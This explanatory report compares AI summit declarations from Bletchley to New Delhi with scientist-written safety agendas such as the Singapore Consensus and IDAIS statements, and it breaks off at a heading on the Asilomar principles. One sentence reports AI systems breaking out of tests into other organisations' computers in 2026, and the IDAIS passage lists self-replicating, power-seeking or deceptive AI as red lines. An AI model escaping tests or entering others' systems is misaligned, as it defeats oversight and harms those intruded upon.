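# Summit declarations on AI safety and research agendas written by scientists

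## What are the two kinds of document?

Since November 2023 governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. At each one, national delegations agreed on at least one text about the benefits and dangers of AI and how their countries should cooperate on it. Over the same years researchers have written documents on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. These documents set out which scientific problems the researchers think the field should work on first. The best known is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore.

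### Summit statements

A summit statement is a text that government delegations agree on at a summit, whether it is called a declaration, statement or communiqué. Officials negotiate the wording, and leaders or ministers adopt it in the name of their governments, so "we" in the text means a group of states. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the states mainly addressed one another. They resolved to cooperate on the risks of the most advanced AI, build safety policies at home and support an international network of scientific research. They also affirmed that the developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe.

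The Bletchley governments also defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model at the frontier in 2023 may therefore be far behind it by 2026. The governments included narrow systems, built for one kind of task, if they could cause harm. In common use, the term means only the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

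All the summit statements in the series are non-binding, meaning they are texts between governments that create political expectations but no duties under international law. A signatory is a government or organisation named on a text as a supporter, and "endorser" means the same where nobody physically signs. The Bletchley Declaration lists countries "represented", the Paris statement lists "signatory countries", and the New Delhi declaration lists "endorsing" countries and organisations. The Seoul texts have no list and give the names in the opening sentence. The texts do not attach different weight to these labels.

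A host can also publish a chair's statement, a summary in its own name whose exact wording the other delegations need not agree on. The UK government published two about the Bletchley summit. *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) covers the whole summit, and *Safety Testing* (2023) covers a single session. Readers of such a statement rely on the host's account of what the other participants accepted.

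Officials negotiating a summit statement put square brackets around words that some delegation has not yet agreed to, and remove the brackets as they settle the disputes. They may then adopt the clean text by a silence procedure, under which it stands unless someone objects before a deadline.

### Research agendas

A research agenda sets out the problems that researchers think their field should work on first. Companies, public bodies and academic groups all write them. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) drew on earlier lists of priorities from the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the US standards agency NIST, several academic groups and Britain's AI safety institute. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain announced the first one a week before the Bletchley summit.

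A planning committee of eight, from universities and research institutes in the United States, China, Canada and Singapore, drafted the Singapore text, and more than 100 conference participants then commented on it. Song and colleagues confined it to technical research on general-purpose AI and left out research on AI policy. They grouped the topics into three areas, which cover how to assess a system's risks, how to build a system people can trust, and how to monitor a system and intervene once it is in use. They hoped to make safety research and development more effective and to help AI scientists and policymakers talk to each other. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the organisers' page, adds industry and the public to the audience. The organisers also call the text a "living document" and still invite comments on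 it, whereas the wording of a summit statement is fixed after adoption and at most new signatories are added.

Contributors took part as individuals, and their views may differ from those of their employers, according to a note beside their names. They included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from the EU's AI Office and from the British, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Nobody listed a US federal agency as an employer. "Written by scientists" is a fair short description of the Singapore Consensus, though civil servants were involved from the start.

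### Two meanings of "consensus"

Delegations adopt a text by diplomatic consensus when none of them objects. A delegation that thinks a paragraph is empty can still let it through, and its silence counts as much as another delegation's warm support. But a single determined objector can hold up the wording for everyone. Where the host publishes a list of those endorsing the text, an unhappy government can also let the others go ahead and stay off the list.

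A document has expert consensus when its authors judge that most of the specialists they consulted would accept its content. Song and colleagues said they aimed to "synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", and the conference organisers wrote that the document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on which research areas are important. No contributor can veto the text, and one who dislikes a paragraph can remain a contributor. A contributor's name is therefore good evidence that they took part, but weaker evidence that they accept every line.

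An expert consensus can be wrong about what most specialists think if the people consulted differ from the rest of the field. A diplomatic consensus can't be mistaken in this way, because it means only that no delegation objected. The Singapore participants came from 11 countries. But their claim is modest, since two researchers who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree that better methods of measuring its dangers are worth having.

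### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summit series began on 1 and 2 November 2023, when Britain, under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, held the AI Safety Summit. The delegations agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. On the second, leaders of ten countries and the EU met the heads of ten AI developers to discuss testing, and Britain published a chair's statement on the outcome. The UK government announced in its press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit a year later.

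The Seoul summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted together on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced three texts that are easy to run together. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), keeps them apart:

- Leaders agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) on the first day. It is a general text on international cooperation over AI.
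- To it they annexed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which deals with safety research alone. In it they stated their ambition to develop an international network that would speed up the science.
- Ministers from a larger group of countries agreed the third text on the second day. "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) reproduces it in full.

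France held its AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with a wider agenda that included access to AI, jobs and energy use. The summit produced the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Reuters reported that the United States and Britain had not signed it. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest.

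About ten weeks later, on 26 April 2025, the scientists met in Singapore. They started from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Song and colleagues count 33 governments that back it. The Seoul ministers had taken note of its interim edition the year before, so the two kinds of document already had a source in common.

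India's AI Impact Summit followed in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes it as the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South. The delegations' declaration has seven pillars, including skills, access to AI resources and trustworthy systems.

### Who is on which text

The numbers in the table come from the texts themselves or from government lists. The Paris list is from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi list is from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

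| Document | Date | Authors | Type | Signatories or contributors | US | China | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | Government delegations | Summit statement | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders' delegations | Summit statement | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
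| Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science | 21 May 2024 | Leaders' delegations | Summit statement (annex to the declaration) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers' delegations | Summit statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Statement | 10–11 February 2025 | Government delegations | Summit statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | Yes |
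| Singapore Consensus | Conference on 26 April 2025 | Researchers, with some officials | Research agenda | More than 100 individuals | Individuals only | Individuals only | Individuals only | Individuals only |
| New Delhi Declaration | 19 February 2026 | Government delegations | Summit statement | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

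Only the Bletchley and New Delhi texts were endorsed by all four powers. The EU, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea endorsed every summit statement.

A government missing from a declaration has not necessarily rejected it. The eleven signatories of the Seoul leaders' texts are exactly the governments, with the EU, that attended the Bletchley session on testing. China was already outside that smaller group, so its absence from the two texts does not by itself show that it rejected the wording. The absences from the ministers' statement are harder to interpret. China, Brazil and Ireland had all supported the Bletchley Declaration but are not listed, while Mexico and New Zealand appear for the first time. Britain's absence from the Paris statement is easier to interpret because its government explained the decision publicly.

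Published counts often differ from the lists. The summary of the British press release on Bletchley counts the EU among the 28 countries, but the body counts it in addition to them, which agrees with the list. For the Seoul ministers' session, the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* reported representatives of 19 countries, while the statement lists 27. Some governments may have joined the statement without sending anyone, or the agency may have counted differently.

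Counts of the Paris signatories also differ. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, Climate Action gives 63, and the Canadian list has 60. This may be partly because hosts tend to keep a text open for signature after the summit, so a count depends on the date it was taken.

The number of countries and organisations endorsing the New Delhi Declaration has grown since the summit. On 21 February 2026, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the total at 88, which Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) broke down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined.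 The foreign ministry's list now has 92 names.

### Since New Delhi

Governments held no further summit in the series between February and the end of October 2026. In July, however, the United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint call for control and international oversight of frontier AI on the margins of the UN General Assembly. Over the summer, AI systems had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries backed the call, but not the United States or China. CNA's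 *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reported that 22 leaders backed it and that it was still open for endorsement. The call has the form of a summit statement, but the two leaders are collecting endorsements for it outside the summit series.

Six days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, as CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reported. A convention is a treaty, so it would bind the states that ratify it, unlike any document in the table. Norway and Finland co-hosted a virtual leaders' meeting on frontier AI safety on 28 October. At the meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a trial system for reporting serious AI incidents across borders, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international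 AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the particle physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its plans, with a budget of nearly six million francs, ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

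## How do officials agree the words of a summit statement?

Officials write a summit statement in the weeks before leaders and ministers meet to adopt it. Governments seldom publish the drafts. The best public record of the drafting comes from the European Union, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates these texts and has to show them to the 27 member governments. Some of its papers have become public, and journalists have obtained others. Outsiders therefore know far more about how the Paris and New Delhi statements were drafted than about those from Bletchley or Seoul.

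### From first draft to adoption

The host government writes the first draft. This gives it an advantage, because the other delegations mostly argue over single words and sentences and leave the host's structure alone. India opened the New Delhi declaration with a Sanskrit motto and arranged it under the seven "chakras", or pillars, of its summit programme. Both remain in the final version (Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

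The host then sends the draft to the delegations, which send back written comments. For the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, the Commission presented drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January, according to the *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025) by the Council of the European Union, where the member governments meet. The officials discussed and commented on the drafts, and on 4 February the Commission submitted a final version that took their comments into account.

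They had little time to read. The agenda for the third meeting, sent out three days ahead, listed only "Doc to follow" under the item on the summit, according to the Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2025). Austria's comments are dated the day of the meeting. The Austrian Parliament's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a catalogue entry, gives only their title, so the public can't tell what Austria asked for or whether France accepted it.

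In the last days of negotiation, more senior people, often the leaders' personal representatives, usually take over the unresolved points and try to settle them by telephone. These calls rarely leave a public record. At least one sentence of the Paris statement changed after 7 February, and no delegation seems to have explained why.

At the summit, the host presents a clean text, which stands if no delegation objects. The host also collects the names of supporters, and can correct or extend that list after the text is final. On the closing day in Paris, the French presidency published the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) with 73 numbered signatories. Estonia appeared twice, and the list included UN bodies, research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face as well as governments. The list from the Prime Minister of Canada has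 only countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, and it includes Cambodia, which was not on the French list.

### Square brackets

A delegation that cannot accept a word or sentence asks the chair to put square brackets around it. If two delegations want different wording, the chair can bracket both versions side by side. The negotiators then work through the brackets one at a time, keeping, changing or deleting the words in each.

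Bracketing disputed text favours whoever objects. Officials can't ask their leaders to adopt a text with brackets still in it, so a bracketed sentence survives only if its supporters persuade every objector before the summit opens. An objector only has to wait. Hosts also want to finish on time, because a summit without a statement looks like a failure, and the quickest way to finish is to delete the sentence. One government can therefore remove a sentence that all the others want, if it cares enough to hold up the whole text. The host can go ahead without the objector, but it loses a lot by doing so when the objector is a leading AI power.

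No bracketed draft of a statement from any of the four AI summits appears to be public. The drafts from Paris and New Delhi that did get out are clean texts, missing only the number of countries and, for New Delhi, their names. A real example on AI has to come from a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, set up a committee to draft a convention on AI.

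In June 2022 the committee's chair proposed the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), with "Framework" in square brackets. The brackets left open how demanding the treaty would be, because a framework convention usually sets out general duties and leaves each state to decide how to meet them, while a convention without that label can go into much more detail. They were still there in January 2023, in the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The delegations then went through that draft in a first reading, and in July the chair issued the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which kept the word without the brackets. The title pages don't show who had doubts about it.

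Negotiators also use other marks for the same purpose. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) explains that the chair marked the chair's own proposals in the July draft to separate them from provisions that delegations had provisionally agreed. The next version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), came out in December after a second reading. It carried a note that all provisions were "subject to preliminary scrutiny reservations". A delegation makes a scrutiny reservation when it is still checking the words with its ministries at home but does not object to them. Any article could therefore come up again in the third and final reading.

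One of the main disputes was over the treaty's coverage of private companies. The question predated the drafts, since *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* lists private actors among the main issues the committee's predecessor discussed. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of national parliamentarians, had wanted the treaty to cover companies since at least 2020. The governments had to find wording they could all accept, and Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that this affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors.

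The resulting rule, in the convention that they adopted in May 2024, has two parts. States must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. They must also address the risks from all other companies, but each state can choose between applying the convention's own obligations and taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. Governments that wanted companies covered could say that they were, while others could keep their own approach. As a result, the same company may face the full rules in one member state and looser ones in another.

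The committee took almost two years from the first draft to adoption. Officials preparing a summit statement have a few weeks, which is rarely long enough to reach a compromise like this one, so they are more likely to delete a disputed sentence.

### The silence procedure

When a text seems ready, the chair can send it to all delegations with a deadline for objections instead of holding another meeting. A delegation that objects in time "breaks silence", and the chair has to reopen the talks or give up.

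In a meeting, the chair has to ask for support, and a hesitant delegation can say that it needs more time. Under the silence procedure, the hesitant delegation has to write a letter in its own name, quite possibly as the only objector, and many doubts are too minor to justify doing so. The deadline can also be hard for a small foreign ministry, which may have one person reading a text that a larger ministry gives to a team.

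UN diplomats used the silence procedure for the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations and put a revised draft under silence that July. Delegations broke the silence, and talks continued into September. The General Assembly then adopted the compact as an annex to a longer agreement, the Pact for the Future. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment to the pact, and the Assembly voted not to consider it.

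The Assembly could do that because it has rules for voting, which a summit lacks. If a delegation breaks silence on a summit statement, the host has to satisfy that delegation, drop the passage or publish the text without that country's name.

There appears to be no public record of whether France or India closed its text in this way. Inside the EU, the member governments approved the Paris text by nearly the opposite method. In its *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Council of the European Union asked each government to state whether it agreed, so silence did not count as consent.

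### What changed in the Paris drafts

Officials had weakened the Paris text before most outsiders saw it. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) quotes an early draft seen by the regulatory news service MLex. In that draft, the participants said of the promises from Bletchley and Seoul, "We committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved". In the final version they only "note" those promises. Hersey also found that the final version no longer mentioned the work of the international network of AI safety institutes.

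The newsletter Transformer obtained a complete draft dated 30 January and published it in *Leaked* a few days before the summit. The draft already has the weaker sentence and does not mention the network, so the governments had made both changes and given up on monitoring at least eleven days before the summit opened.

Early wording of the Paris statement probably also survives in a pledge on AI at work that companies at the summit could join. The introduction to *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (Asians in Tech, 2025) quotes the statement as saying that participants had set out "to close all digital divides" and "to protect human rights, fundamental freedoms and the environment". Neither phrase is in the published version. The use of an older draft would fit with Hersey (2025), who reported on 4 February in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft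 documents show* that the latest drafts had scaled back the ambitions on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Draft of 30 January | Text of 7 February | Published text, 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises from Bletchley and Seoul | "clear monitoring of the progress achieved" | "we note the voluntary commitments" | Same as 30 January | Same as 30 January |
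| Digital divides | "close all digital divides" | "bridge digital divides" | Same as 30 January | Same as 30 January |
| Work on AI governance | Not public | "take notes of efforts and discussions" in other forums | "worked towards a mapping of existing areas" | Same as 30 January |
| Countries taking part | Not public | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |

The 7 February text in the third row comes from the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a paper for the member governments. Its sentence about "mapping" replaced an older one, which was back by 11 February. The EU governments had finished voting on the evening of 6 February, and the covering note to the 7 February paper mentions only "a minor update in the title". They therefore seem to have approved a sentence that the final statement does not contain.

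France and India had set up a working group on AI governance with 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations. It met for seven months and tried to draw up what its co-chairs called a "cartography" of the field. The co-chairs, Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry, then issued the outcome in their own names. Asians in Tech's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* reproduces their text. A likely explanation is that some delegation did not want to endorse the group's work and a statement by the co-chairs let the hosts publish it anyway, but none of the public documents confirms this.

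Little else in the text changed after 30 January, so experts' criticism of the leaked draft also applies to the final version. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI safety institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes" and had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. But Nick Moës, who runs the policy organisation The Future Society, called the planned observatory on AI's energy use, which remains in the final text, an "important step forward". Neither had much chance of changing the wording, because the delegations had almost finished by the time the draft leaked.

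### What changed in the New Delhi drafts

India had settled the words of its declaration even earlier. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a "revised" draft that went to national officials on 10 February 2026, nine days before the adoption. The draft has the word "number" in brackets in place of the number of countries, and the brackets here mark a blank, not a dispute. The list of endorsing countries at the end has three placeholders, A, B and C. On 13 February the member governments received the same text for approval, still without names, in the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

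Nearly all the changes between that draft and the text on the embassy's website are corrections of language. "Complimentarily" became "complementarity", "work to fostering" became "work to foster", and a comma was added. The list of endorsers also changed, and now has 89 names. Officials spent the last days looking for endorsers, and any bargaining over substance took place before 10 February.

The draft of that date is already cautious. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and in it the governments "take note of" seven initiatives, including a charter on sharing AI resources and a network of scientific institutions. In a diplomatic text, to "take note of" something is to acknowledge that it exists, without approving it or promising to join. A government that dislikes an initiative can usually accept that phrase, so a host that wants both to mention its projects and to get many endorsements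 has good reason to use it.

Officials and commentators disagree about how much a summit's size affects agreement on its statement. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that consensus was much harder to reach in France because the summit brought together more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries. Jessica Galissaire, who studies digital policy, told Euronews (2025) that when many countries draft together, looking for the smallest common denominator "often leads to a very weak statement, or even platitudes". The New Delhi summit fits her account better, because India found more endorsers than France had, including the United States and Britain, for a text that asked very little of them.

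A host can also lower expectations through the title. According to a commentary on eTrade for all, France chose "statement" over "declaration" for the Paris summit as part of a deliberate reduction in ambition. That may be true, but the title is a poor guide to the contents, since India went back to "declaration" for a text that mostly lists things governments had noted.

### When the delegations cannot agree

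When officials deadlock over a passage, they most often delete it. The next most common solution is to weaken its main verb until nobody objects. Both happened in Paris, where the network of institutes disappeared from the text and "committed" became "note". A host can also leave a difficult subject out from the start. At Seoul, governments had agreed to identify the levels at which the risks from an advanced model would be severe, and aimed to develop proposals before the French summit. Transformer noted that the Paris draft did not mention these thresholds. Leaving a subject out avoids an argument, but it also lets an earlier promise lapse without any government having to oppose it openly.

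Other methods keep the substance of a statement but change who endorses it. Britain used two of them at Bletchley, where it wanted China and the United States to agree to the same text.

The British government has not published its exchanges with Beijing, so the bargain has to be inferred from the finished declaration and from what ministers said at the time. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which suited governments that feared the most advanced systems. It also includes fairness, privacy, transparency and human rights in a list of concerns, which suited governments more worried about present problems. The delegations recognised that their "approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which left China and every other signatory free to regulate AI in their own way. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game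 changer*, found few firm commitments in the text and was not surprised, since it was a compromise between rivals with conflicting legal systems.

The British also kept the declaration separate from the more sensitive talks. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, welcomed China's attendance but said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions in which Britain was working with "like-minded countries". China supported the declaration but was not in the second day's smaller meeting on testing new models. Including joint testing in the declaration would have required China to accept the plan and the United States to accept China's part in it, and neither seems likely. Keeping the subject to a smaller group allowed Britain to get China's support for a broad declaration and still agree a more specific plan with other countries.

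The British government published a chair's statement setting out the plan for governments and companies to work together on testing new models before and after release. This form suited a meeting that mixed leaders with company executives, because a company cannot adopt a declaration between states. It also meant that British officials did not have to clear each line with every government. However, other participants can later say that the chair went further than they did, and readers have no agreed text to check this against.

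Scholars at Bletchley had more freedom than the diplomats. Meyer cited a *Financial Times* report that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than the declaration did. He added that this was not yet China's official position.

Governments that cannot agree on shared words may each publish their own account. The United States and China did this in September 2026, after Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. On 25 September Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and said both sides had agreed to that name, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Beijing said that it valued Washington's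 use of the other term, but did not adopt it.

The two governments can start talking without first settling what "super intelligence" means or whether it is the right subject, and each can use the name it prefers for the talks at home. But without a common text, other countries have to work out from two separate announcements what the two governments have agreed to discuss.

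## How do scientists write a joint research agenda?

Much like diplomats, scientists start a joint agenda by having a small group write a draft and a larger group comment on it. The process then differs from diplomacy because no contributor has a veto or has to represent a government. The Singapore Consensus is the best example, since its organisers have now been through the process twice.

### The meeting of 26 April 2025

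Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that supplied two of the writing coordinators, organised the 2025 meeting with support from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, according to SCAI's *International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety*. SCAI, the Singapore Conference on AI, is a series that began in December 2023 with a meeting that drew up 12 questions about the future of AI. SCAI did not name a funder for the 2025 event, but the government probably paid for most of it, since its own agency was the organiser.

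SCAI had planned for 50 participants. In the end more than 100 took part. The timing probably helped, because one of the main academic conferences on machine learning was bringing some 8,500 people to Singapore for the same week. The host minister, Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, gave that figure and thanked the eight members of the planning committee for shaping the programme:

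- Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj, from the Mila institute in Montreal
- Dawn Song and Stuart Russell, from the University of California, Berkeley
- Max Tegmark, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- Luke Ong, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore
- Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, from Tsinghua University in Beijing

Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The news agency AFP called him a conference organiser in *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025), published by The Star. Officials and scientists therefore shared the work of convening the meeting, although outsiders can't tell exactly who decided on the invitations.

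### From draft to published text

The writers made a first draft by sorting research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and the earlier lists into three areas. They then revised the draft several times as participants commented in writing and in person.

The participants had more influence over the document's contents than over its structure. The programme, which SCAI (2025) last updated two days before the meeting, already had one session for each of the three areas in the final document. The committee therefore had the same drafting advantage as a summit host.

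They also had only five hours together, made up of three sessions and an hour of small-group discussion, or about three minutes for each of 100 people. Most of the detailed comments must have come in writing. The organisers published the document on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting.

### How the writers dealt with disagreement

Song and colleagues described rounds of comments but no vote or minimum level of support. The writers therefore had to judge whether a point had broad agreement. The organisers do not seem to have published the drafts or comments, so readers can't see which proposals the writers rejected or who objected to those they kept.

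Leaving out AI policy avoided some disputes, because participants from rival countries and companies would have disagreed most about it. The writers could also include topics without ranking them by importance, so a researcher who thought one of them was minor had no strong reason to object.

A glossary helped scientists with contested words. The United States and China could not agree in September 2026 on whether to use "super intelligence" in the name of their talks. Two months earlier, researchers from both countries had contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a revised text that defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "can accomplish any cognitive work far beyond human level". According to a note in the glossary, the definitions apply only to that report. A contributor could therefore accept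 the definition for one document, whereas a government that accepts a name for official talks may have to live with it for years.

The writers can also admit that a disagreement remains. In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues reported a high level of agreement on priorities but added that not all contributors agreed on how best to rank the research objectives. They did not say who disagreed or about which objectives, so readers cannot tell whether the disagreement was between countries, between companies and academics, or between people with different views of the danger.

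The list of contributors does not show how much each person wrote or whether the writers accepted their comments. But the writers listed the committee and the writing coordinators separately from the other contributors, so it is clear who had the most control over the text.

### The 2026 edition

The organisers have since revised their "living document". At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Singapore announced a second meeting, according to MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet from the digital ministry. Before the meeting, three non-profits, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, held a workshop in Singapore, with IMDA's support, on what the next edition should change. According to their invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, ethicists and policy specialists were welcome as well as technical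 researchers, and people who had never read the Consensus could come. The hosts had to approve each registration, and 38 people were listed as attending.

The main meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new edition is dated July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The writers added a fourth area, on how society can prepare for failures and misuse of AI. They also added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

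The committee also grew, from eight members in 2025 to a steering committee of 14. All eight original members stayed, and the six newcomers included Lee Wan Sie of IMDA and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up. The first committee had no members from government or industry bodies. Four of the secretariat's seven members came from IMDA, and the rest came from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, and the Future of Life Institute.

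Each edition has its own list of contributors, so someone who worked only on the first has not accepted the second. If the organisers had instead kept changing a single text under a single list, they would gradually have attached people's names to sentences those people had never seen.

### Signing one text: the International Dialogues on AI Safety

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a small group of Chinese and Western scientists meets for a few days and signs a joint statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings, near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. The first was at Ditchley Park from 18 to 20 October 2023, less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU,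 2025), credits the statement from that meeting to 19 people. Five of them later sat on the Singapore planning committee.

People who sign such a statement accept the whole text, and anyone who doesn't can leave their name off, so a signature is stronger evidence of a person's views than a place on the Singapore list. Signatures also show who supported which statement. The profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* show that the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed the first three statements, while Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, signed those from Beijing and Venice.

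A group of this size can agree on more pointed demands. The scientists in Beijing called for red lines, or limits that no developer should cross. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, these rule out systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice the scientists asked states to support AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and fund research into independent ways of checking safety claims, according to a summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Only the last is a request for research. In their statements the scientists mostly tell governments and companies what to do, whereas the Singapore writers mostly recommend topics for researchers to study.

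Agreement within the smaller group is also weaker evidence of agreement in the wider field. Nineteen people who came to Ditchley because they were worried about extreme risks could be expected to agree that those risks deserve attention. Their statements are better evidence that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on specific wording, which had been in some doubt.

Scientists can also go further than their governments. Meyer reported that the stricter statement that several Chinese academics at Bletchley had signed dealt with AI's "existential risk to humanity", and that it also went further than President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that week. Meyer did not name the statement, but the Ditchley statement is a likely candidate, since it was new at the time and had Chinese signatories.

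The academics could sign because they committed only themselves. Chinese officials had to consider how the declaration would affect their own laws and their relations with Washington, but they could treat the academics' statement as private opinion. The academics were not entirely free of their government, though. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin work at Tsinghua, a state university, which gives them reasons not to sign things that officials strongly oppose. Their signatures therefore show what they think and suggest that Beijing did not mind them saying so.

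### Counting support: the Asilomar principles

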